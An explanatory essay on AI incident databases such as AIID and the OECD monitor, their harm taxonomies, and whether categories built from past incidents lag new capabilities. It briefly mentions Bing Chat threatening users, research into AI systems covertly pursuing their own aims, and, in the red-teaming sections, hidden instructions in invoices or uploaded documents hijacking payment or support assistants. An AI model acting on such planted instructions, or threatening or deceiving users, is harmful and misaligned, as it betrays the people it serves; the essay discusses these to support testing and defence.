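# Why harm categories built from past AI incidents lag behind new capabilities

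## How AI incidents are recorded and sorted into categories of harm

An AI incident database publicly records events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or nearly did. The idea comes from older industries. Aviation authorities collect accident reports to prevent repeat failures, and security engineers share a catalogue of known software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) name that catalogue as an inspiration for their project.

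Three collections of AI incidents matter most here. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, now maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is independent of any government.

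People who test AI systems before release can't read thousands of news stories about past incidents. Researchers therefore sort the incident records into a manageable number of categories of harm or failure, called a taxonomy, which testers can use to decide what to look for.

### What counts as an incident

AIID's editors define an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played an important role. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the system need not be the main cause. The editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The harm need only be "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether it is true.

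The choice of the word "incident" affects what AIID records. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) reviews the alternatives from 2018. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" exclude intentional harm, while "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" do not refer to events. AIID therefore includes both voice-cloning scams and robotaxi crashes, but a danger that has not yet produced an event has no natural place among its incidents.

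The OECD uses two terms where AIID uses one. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
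- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of the same four harms.

A near miss, which falls between these two, is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car drives through the light and injures a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, that is a near miss. If the junction is empty, there is neither harm nor a near miss, but the fault remains and could injure someone later.

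All three collections would count the first case as an incident, but they treat the second differently. AIID's editors also count the second as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's examples, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, while one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. Under the OECD's definitions, the car that narrowly misses a pedestrian is a hazard because no harm resulted. AIAAIC's definition covers any sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm", so it counts both cases as incidents. That wording comes from a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The paper finds that most definitions written for policy require actual harm, with some legal exceptions,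 while broader ones also include harm that might have happened.

The car at the empty junction is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but it is harder to classify in AIID. AIID's editors record dangers that have not yet become events as "issues", and a fault that endangered nobody would seem to belong there. Yet one of AIID's earliest incidents concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, which Paeth and colleagues cite as an example of near harm. Even with written definitions, editors have to use a good deal of judgment when a case is unclear.

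### How an event becomes a record

Anyone can submit a report to AIID. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, and several reports may describe one event. Human editors decide whether a report belongs to an existing incident or justifies a new one with its own number. Atherton and McGregor set five questions for a new incident: whether there is a specific event, whether the editor can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate.

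By default, the editors exclude forecasts, thought experiments, speculative scenarios, errors that stay inside testing, and proof-of-concept attacks that harmed nobody. An invented legal citation counts as an incident if it appears in a brief filed with a court, but not if a lawyer catches it in a private draft. A research paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to some attack is recorded as an "issue" rather than an incident. Editors can make exceptions when a source documents a concrete event, but a harm normally enters the incident collection only after something has happened outside the laboratory.

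One faulty chatbot can fail thousands of people in the same way, and AIID cannot open a record for each of them. Its editors call a distinct event a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. They may still record it as a full incident if listing it as a variant would hide something important, such as a different institution's response.

McGregor counted 6,173 reports in AIID by May 2026. The number of incidents is much smaller. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new incident numbers for May, June and July 2026, the last of which was 1618. The true total may be slightly lower than 1,618 because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

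The OECD's monitor relies on software where AIID relies on editors. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same happening. AIM takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day, and passes them through several steps:

1. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model then labels the remainder as incident, hazard or unrelated.
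2. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles. If most of an event's articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
3. Another model writes a title and summary, and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country.
4. The software compares the new summary with existing ones, picks out the ten closest, and asks a model whether the new event belongs with any of them. If none fits, AIM gains a new entry.

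The OECD's monitor collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that the system is likely to mistake later coverage for a separate event, which would raise the count. Its methodology page also gives inconsistent figures for new incidents and hazards, with around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another.

In mid-September 2026 the OECD's AIM listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of incidents in AIID. The two totals are not directly comparable, because AIM also counts hazards and its models admit material that AIID's editors would normally reject. One AIM entry from that month, for example, records a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats to national security. AIAAIC, like AIID, accepts submissions from the public. All three databases can record an event only if somebody has made it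 public, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) judge in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built on news capture only a fraction of the harm from AI.

### Sorting by damage and sorting by cause

A taxonomy can classify an incident by its outcome, such as injury or financial loss, or by the mechanism that caused the harm, such as deliberate misuse or a technical fault. AIID hosts taxonomies of both kinds and does not favor either. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) sets out the principle behind this approach, that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently.

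The AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts mainly by outcome. Hoffmann and Frase developed it through discussions with other organisations and a year of annotating about 100 AIID incidents. Under the framework, AI harm requires four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material and a third party can verify it; the suggested categories cover injuries and other threats to physical safety, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes biased treatment, violations of privacy or civil rights, detrimental content and damage to democratic norms. CSET's annotators disagreed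 more often about intangible harm. One disputed case involved an automated camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball.

The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that might occur, but the version for AIID drops this distinction for intangible harms because news reports rarely give enough detail to tell the two apart. The framework has an "Other" category for harms that fit nowhere else, and users can add their own categories, but the list mostly reflects what annotators found in the records. An incident-built category is one that researchers draw up by sorting recorded incidents.

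The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy sorts incidents by how the harm happened. For each incident, the annotator records what the system was for (recognising faces, say), which technology it used, and which technical failure led to the harm. Public reports rarely contain the engineering details, so the annotator also marks each label as "known" if the sources establish it or "potential" if an expert considers it likely.

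The third family has a different origin. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of risks that researchers extracted from published documents, including government and industry reports, journal articles and preprints. By the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) it contained more than 1,700 coded risks. Its compilers organised them in two ways and only later did others apply the results to incidents. The causal taxonomy has three variables: the entity behind the risk (human, AI or other), whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven headings:

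- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harms;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

Beneath these sit 24 subdomains, or 23 in the version on the AI Incident Database website.

The MIT scheme has categories for harms that no database has recorded, because the literature it draws on includes predictions. One subdomain covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at developing weapons, and another covers the welfare of AI systems themselves. These resemble forward-looking categories, which people create by reasoning about what a system can do or will soon be able to do. But the scheme is only partly forward-looking, because much of the literature describes harms that had already happened.

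Sidhu and colleagues place the domain taxonomy with the schemes that sort by harm. That is true of some of its headings, but "malicious actors and misuse" describes a cause, as does the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". The difference between the schemes is easier to see with two events that Hoffmann and Frase describe. In the first, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud and treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. In the second, a scammer used a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person, to take several hundred thousand dollars from a British firm. The schemes' definitions suggest labels along these lines:

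| Scheme | Dutch benefits system | Deepfake scam |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Financial loss (tangible); differential treatment (intangible) | Financial loss (tangible) |
| GMF | Goal: detecting fraud. Failure: bias in the model | Goal: producing synthetic media. Failure: none, as the tool worked |
| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; after deployment | Human; intentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain | Discrimination and toxicity | Malicious actors and misuse |

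CSET's scheme puts both events under financial loss, although a tester would need quite different methods to find each problem. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a reader could fairly label the entity behind the Dutch case as the officials who chose nationality as a risk factor rather than the software.

Such judgements take time, which has limited how many incidents are classified. When AIID held just over 750 incidents in 2024, annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 of them and GMF to 188. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead uses a large language model to read AIID's reports and label each incident under five schemes: the causal taxonomy, the domains, the subdomains, the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act, and a severity score for each of ten types of harm.

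The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot that tested how far the labels can be trusted. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on joint answers, which the researchers used to score eight models. The experts themselves agreed only modestly on severity, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After the researchers refined the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classification schemes. However, they refined the instructions on the same ten incidents, and the sample is so small that changing one label moves some of the scores by a tenth. The pilot supports the view that a model can sort incidents about as consistently as people do, though it also shows that people are not very consistent.

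### From a category to a test

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. A red team has limited time and almost unlimited things to try, so it needs a list to start from. Sidhu and colleagues note that checks before release can test for failures that somebody anticipated. Whoever writes the list therefore decides much of what the testers can find.

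*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) argues that incident data become more valuable when people use them to prevent a recurrence, by linking past events to present deployments that carry the same risk. In one incident from Atherton's list, a Meta support chatbot reportedly enabled attackers to take over prominent Instagram accounts. Under the MIT scheme, this would fit the subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks. A tester at a bank that is about to launch its own support chatbot could start from that category and work out the equivalent attack, in which an impostor persuades the chatbot to change the contact details on a customer's account. The tester would then write out specific attempts, such as posing as a customer who has lost a phone or hiding an instruction in an uploaded document, and decide what result counts as a failure before running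 them.

How much work a category leaves for a tester depends on whether it names a harm or a mechanism. A tester given the category "financial loss" knows which damage to watch for but not what to type. A mechanism such as impersonation suggests what to attempt, though it may not show who would be harmed or how badly.

In threat modelling, the analyst starts from the system instead of the record of past incidents, and works out in advance who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with which of the system's capabilities. If the bank's chatbot can also move money between accounts, a threat model would include theft by that route even if no database contained an example. The list goes to the red team in the same way.

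Some people argue that categories built from incidents will always lag behind the technology, because they cannot include harms that depend on capabilities not yet in use. Others consider real events the best available guide, because they give testers repeatable cases grounded in fact.

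## The case that categories built from incidents trail new capabilities

People who expect a lag argue from the order of events. Researchers cannot categorize a harm until someone has recorded it, nobody can record it until it has happened, and it cannot happen until a system with the necessary capability is in use. A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that yet, and it is fielded once people outside the developer are using a system that has it. The lag is the time between a capability becoming available and testers having a category for the harms it enables.

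### From a capability to a test

Suppose a developer builds an assistant that can pay bills from a customer's bank account, and a fraudster could divert the money by hiding an instruction in an invoice. Before testers routinely check for this fraud, the developer has to release the assistant, enough people have to use it, and the fraud has to succeed. Someone then has to notice the fraud, and someone has to report it. After that, an editor has to record the report, an annotator has to classify the incident, researchers have to create a category for it, and a tester has to write a test for that category. Each of these nine steps takes time, and most also filter out some cases.

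Release can be slow, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), leading AI companies have internal systems that are more capable than those available to the public. While the assistant is still inside the company, the fraud cannot reach a customer, and AIID's editors would normally exclude failures in testing. If the developer never releases it, no public incident follows, however dangerous it would have been. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that other capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after deployment and create types of incident that nobody anticipated.

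A rare harm is unlikely to occur until people have used the system many times. If a fraud succeeds once in 100,000 payments, a trial of 1,000 payments has about a 99% chance of including no cases. Other harms occur only when somebody has a motive to cause them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. They also report that its use for manipulation in the real world has been documented but is not yet widespread.

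Some harms also take a long time to develop. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI and found growing discussion of grief over discontinued AI companions. This grief could occur only after users had become attached to a companion and its maker had withdrawn it.

The people affected then have to notice the harm and connect it with AI. A customer whose money is missing will notice quickly but may blame a stolen password. Subtle harms are harder to see. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell observe in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making harmful statements about a group, but such models still express less obvious biases. Companies' monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people,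 rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Those who notice a problem may prefer not to publicise it. In 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the choices that had led to them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims, argues that journalists favour incidents that are novel, emotive or fatal. Technical failures in which nobody died are therefore less likely to reach a database. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, but those reports go to the authorities.

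A report that reaches AIID still has to describe an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) write in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after AIID opened, reports that described dangers but no event had built up in its review queue.

Sorting the incidents takes further work, and language models can now do much of it, but missing detail is harder to fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. It gives the example of two vehicle collisions, one in which the car failed to detect braking and one in which it failed to understand a stop sign. An annotator might record the same harm and technical cause for both, although a tester would need a different test for each.

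A single odd incident usually ends up under "other" or the nearest existing heading, and researchers may wait for several similar cases before adding a new category. Rowe and colleagues note that taxonomies that rely on expert consultation are expensive to revise. Once the category exists, it is easier to build a test for a diverted payment than for a harm such as emotional dependence, which may take months to appear.

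Each step adds to the total delay and loses a share of the remaining cases. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, if each of the nine steps let through 80% of the cases that reached it, only 13% would make it to the end. If the whole process took 18 months and developers released an important new capability every six months, testers would always lack categories for roughly the last three capabilities. A common kind of harm can still get a category after most of its cases are lost, because testers need only some of them. Harms are most likely to be missed altogether if they are rare, hard to notice or embarrassing to the only people who know about them.

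### What a count of zero means

A simple model shows why an empty category can be misleading:

recorded incidents = uses of the capability × harms per use × chance that somebody records a harm

Only the middle term describes how dangerous the capability is. Abraham, Chen and colleagues similarly argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident counts mix true rates of harm with the scale of deployment, reporting delays and media attention. They used AIID's records alone to infer how autonomous-vehicle incidents had developed over time, then compared the results with reports that California requires companies to file. The two agreed little better than chance, at 0.062 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Voluntary reports in aviation have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that, according to NASA, the reports it collects cannot show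 how often incidents happen in total or whether they are becoming more common.

The table applies the model to three invented capabilities.

| Capability | Uses | Harms per use | Chance of a record | Expected records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Established | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| In limited release | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Not yet released | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |

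The capability in limited release is 1,000 times as dangerous per use as the established one, but it has about a 61% chance of leaving no record in the database. The unreleased capability is certain to have no recorded incidents, so finding none gives an analyst no reason to change an estimate of its danger.

Finding no incident records becomes more informative as use grows. If the expected number of records were three, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. An analyst who finds none can therefore rule out, with roughly 95% confidence, any rate of harm above three divided by the product of the number of uses and the chance that a harm is recorded. For the capability in limited release, this means only that fewer than about 6 in 100 uses cause harm. For a capability with 10 million uses and no records, the limit falls to about 6 in a million.

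The same reasoning applies to the space shuttle Challenger, one of Casper and colleagues' examples. It flew nine successful missions before exploding in 1986, and they argue that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. An explosion was effectively certain to be recorded. Even so, if each flight carried the same independent risk, nine successes could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight at the same level of confidence.

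Some harms are also more likely to be recorded than others. A fatal accident involving a popular product will probably make the news, so a lack of reports is better evidence that no such accident has happened than that no subtle bias has occurred.

### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Applied to incidents, the Good-Turing estimate is:

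chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen category ≈ categories seen exactly once ÷ all incidents

If one incident were removed from the record, its category would disappear only if that incident was its sole example. The proportion of such incidents is therefore the proportion that would have needed a new category if all the others were already known. The method assumes that the next incident is about as likely to need one. If a database holds 1,000 incidents and 20 of its categories contain exactly one each, the estimate is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%, so about one in the next 50 incidents should need a new category.

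The estimate covers only probability, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The missing 2% could consist of one category or a hundred, and the harms could be trivial or catastrophic.

The estimate also depends on how fine the categories are. With 1,000 incidents under seven broad headings, probably no heading would contain exactly one case, and the estimate would be zero. If every incident had its own category, the estimate would be 100%. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect with data from wearable sensors. When they divided 14 activities into 44 states and then into 78, the share of the data in states with too few examples rose. A low estimate for incidents may therefore mean only that the headings are broad.

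Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea for developers deciding when to stop testing. They used a language model to identify failures in real coding-agent sessions and grouped the failures into 538 categories. When they repeatedly sampled from these sessions, they needed 3,045 sessions on average before their method could certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

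Li and colleagues' basic guarantee assumes that every task comes independently from one fixed distribution, so the mix of tasks does not change. They can relax this assumption if testers know how much more or less likely each task is in deployment than in testing, and if that ratio has an upper limit. The method then gives more weight to failures on tasks that the tests under-represent. A new capability breaks the upper limit, because a task that no available system could attempt last year had a probability of zero in last year's data. There are also no past failures on that task to reweight. If the rate of new failures could change arbitrarily between observations, Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless", because past observations would give no information about future ones.

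Suppose that a new capability causes 10% of the incidents after the first 1,000 in the database, and that all of these need new categories. If the other 90% still need new categories at the originally estimated rate of 2%, the chance that the next incident needs one is 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%, almost six times the original estimate. If only a tenth of the incidents from the new capability need new categories, the chance is 2.8%. The first 1,000 incidents cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

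Incident reports may not suit the Good-Turing method even without a new capability, because one widely reported scam can lead journalists to look for more of the same. *Just Wing It* (2024) examines sequences in which each observation tends to repeat the previous one. Few categories in such sequences occur exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate can stay too low however large the sample grows.

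### Categories that go out of date

Categories can also lag after incidents have reached the database, if the headings describe technology that has since changed. Sidhu and colleagues raise this as an open question. They suggest that a taxonomy based on methods or technologies and designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They do not report having tested this on a real taxonomy. If they are right, such a database could contain thousands of incidents involving language models, and a tester who relied on its headings would learn almost nothing about how they happened.

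Researchers can add categories, but this makes it harder to compare years. If they add a category for language models in 2023, an apparent rise in such incidents could partly reflect the new label unless they also reclassify older records. Sidhu and colleagues ask how a set of categories can remain meaningful without continual revision.

Categories that name the damage should last longer, because "financial loss" made sense before transformers and still does. The GMF taxonomy's labels for technologies and technical failures are more useful to a tester but more likely to need revision.

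Forward-looking categories create a different mismatch, which Sidhu and colleagues also leave unresolved. If an annotator finds no incidents in the MIT scheme's category for dangerous capabilities, the count model applies again, and the category could be empty because the danger is small or because few people have had access to a system with such capabilities.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues make a broader version of the argument, about government policy. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They attribute it to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers having information about their systems that outsiders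 lack. Commercial pressure and slow institutions make the dilemma worse. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years.

The lag is evidence for only one side of this dilemma, the downside of waiting. The report also recognises a downside to acting too soon, and it describes incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence, so it is not an argument against incident databases.

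Casper and colleagues argue that a policy that relies too heavily on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems, including those without precedent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends using modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harms. Rowe and colleagues write that research on AI harm tends to trail development and deployment, which leaves people reacting to harm instead of preventing it. But they also criticise threat modelling because it cannot anticipate every harm that emerges in a particular setting or over a long period.

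The founders of the AI Incident Database accepted part of this argument from the start. The database's post *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* describes some incidents as "failures of imagination" and says the database exists to ensure they happen only once. For these failures, the database can help only after the first case. The post also argues that more diverse teams could have prevented many other incidents without needing a real example first. One such incident involved a passport photo checker that wrongly reported that Asian people's eyes were closed. Developers didn't need a new capability to foresee that problem, so some of the delay in recognising harms depends on who is looking for them.

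### What an empty record cannot establish

Incident records contain no information about the harm that a capability not yet in use would do to the public, because it produces zero incidents whether it is harmless or disastrous. Finding no incidents should therefore not change an analyst's view of how dangerous the capability is. This argument does not show that any particular harm is likely.

People can misuse a lack of recorded incidents either to dismiss a predicted harm or to support the prediction. In 2024 several members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create weapons capable of them. If few people had yet used models with the relevant capabilities, a lack of incidents could not have shown whether the models would cause such harm. It is also a mistake to treat the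 lag as evidence for whichever harm somebody has imagined. A red team cannot test for everything, and knowing that the categories lag does not help it choose what to test.

In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate against. Their objection and the argument for a lag both start from this lack of past data. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates. Casper and colleagues instead favour rules that require developers to investigate risks and disclose what they find. An advantage of such rules is that a government can adopt them without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

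Before a capability is released, evidence about it has to come from sources other than public incidents. In the count model, red-teaming adds uses before release, and the testers are likely to notice and record a failure. But a test may not resemble ordinary use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources.

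The argument also does not establish how long the lag is. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them tried a new feature once in its first week, a harm that occurred once in a million uses would produce about 700 cases that week. For products this widely used, harm could follow release very quickly, and most of the delay would come before release or after the harm.

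Not every new capability requires a new category. If a fraudster tricks the bill-paying assistant with a hidden instruction, the customer loses money through a security attack. Existing taxonomies cover both financial loss and security attacks, so testers could find the problem before release by applying those categories to the new product.

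## The case for building tests on real events

People who build tests from incident records can accept that the first case of a new harm will usually come before its category. They argue that designers are poor at predicting how their own systems will fail, so a list made without studying real failures will have gaps too. Real cases expose failures nobody thought of. They also make it harder for analysts to test only the dangers they already find interesting, and they give some idea of which harms deserve attention first.

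### The lesson from aviation

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) and drew its argument from aviation, crediting shared databases of past accidents with much of the improvement in air safety. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. That drop also reflects five decades of improvements in aircraft and training, so it does not show how much the databases contributed.

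McGregor complained that companies repeat one another's mistakes because even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what could go wrong. In one example, a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because an image recognition system had picked up her photograph on the side of a bus. An engineer working on a self-driving car might never think to study jaywalking cameras, but the car could also mistake a picture of a person for a person. McGregor concluded that safety tests must include such cases.

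McGregor pointed out one limit of the comparison, which is that aircraft accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for almost anything. A faulty part in one airliner is a reason to check every other airliner of that type, but people can learn little about a coding assistant from a faulty benefits system.

Aviation investigators also have much better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a scheme investigators use to classify causes at four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organisation's influence. Public AI records rarely contain enough detail for that. The analogy therefore supports collecting fuller records more than it supports relying on the present ones.

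### Failures that designers missed

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used incident records in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* to argue that scholars and policymakers tended to assume AI products work and worry about what a working product might do, when many products did not work. For example, Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. A red team that asked only how somebody might abuse the system would have missed this failure.

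Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 cases, mainly from AIAAIC, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They repeatedly labelled the cases and merged the labels into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product could do. Because they selected only failures, their sample cannot show how common failures are compared with misuse.

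Some of their judgements now look wrong. They called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature. They also thought that concerns about language models relied on hype about realistic fake content, although they accepted that the threats were credible. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that within two years, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported that state-sponsored hackers from four countries were using ChatGPT for phishing and similar deception. Although records from 2012 to 2021 captured the failures of those years well, they were a poor guide to how people would use the next generation of models.

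More recent products have also failed in ways that seem obvious afterwards. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of Bing's chatbot, whose developers evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns. Google's developers seem never to have tested the Gemini image generator on historical figures. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

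A larger testing effort would not necessarily have caught these problems. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that testers who work from a fixed list cannot find a harm that developers left off it, whether people or programs carry out the attacks. Gaikwad found that a current open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, responded to non-English prompts with harms that English benchmarks missed. But a list built from incidents has the same flaw once testers treat it as complete. Gaikwad proposes bringing in evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

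Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, found that incidents do not always reveal new categories. Kong cites RealHarm, a collection of real failures in language-model applications, for the concern that categories derived from theory or regulation can miss how deployed systems fail. To build a list of risks to children, Kong took categories from five guidelines by three expert organisations, then searched AIID and AIAAIC for anything the experts had missed. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted the experts' categories. Kong's explanation is that reported incidents tend to be extreme. The experts may also have known about some of the incidents, in which case the comparison understates how much incidents contributed to their categories.

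The incidents were more useful for filling in the categories. Kong gave a language model the titles and descriptions of 13 incidents involving education and had it write 65 harmful requests, such as one for a way to cheat on a maths test. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe requests, caught only about half of them. The requests were still generated guesses at what users might have typed, so the test was only partly based on real events.

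### Six ways that AI causes harm

Hoffmann's study for CSET is the fullest attempt to work out from real events how AI causes harm. CSET's researchers had already annotated more than 200 AIID incidents using the framework that sorts harms into tangible and intangible. Hoffmann traced the events in each case from the system's deployment to the damage and found six recurring mechanisms. Only the first three in the table involve somebody who intends harm.

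| Mechanism | How the harm happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to cause harm | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Users wrote prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards |
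| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home care for more than 19% of people in the programme |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not correct it | Reviewers ruled more than half of flagged English tests invalid, although the software had flagged 97% of all tests |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does not suit its setting | Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff unpredictable hours and pay |

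CSET had not chosen the original incidents at random, and AIID had grown by more than 50% since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore also classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still applied. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because the reports did not identify the underlying model. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200.

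This check gives some assurance that the six mechanisms describe AIID as a whole, not just the cases that inspired them. It is not very demanding, because a category as broad as "AI failure" can include almost any malfunction. Hoffmann also gives no measure of how often two people would assign the same mechanism to a case, and the check doesn't test whether the six mechanisms can cover harms from new capabilities.

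The last two mechanisms in the table are the best evidence for starting with real events, because a red team that only tries to make a model misbehave would probably miss both. Starbucks' software did what its designers wanted, and in a sense so did ShotSpotter, a system Chicago's police used to detect gunfire. Over six years, ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers became slower to reach people who had called the emergency number. Finding that problem in advance would have required studying how the police allocate their time. Similarly, testing whether supervisors will overrule a faulty system requires human supervisors.

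Using records limits the analyst's own bias, partly because a second analyst can go back to the same 200 incidents and dispute the labels. A list drawn up from imagination is harder to check. However, the records also reflect journalists' preference for attention-grabbing events, and Hoffmann warns that AIID may underrepresent integration harm as a result. Some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents.

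### Whether more capable systems do more harm

Hoffmann's most disputed finding is that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability. Many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. For example, COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hoffmann objects to policies that judge which systems are dangerous by their broad capability, often measured by the computing power used in training.

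The finding is an inference from examples, not a calculated correlation. Hoffmann also puts it more cautiously, saying that a system's tendency to cause harm is "not always tied to its capabilities", and the examples fully support that version.

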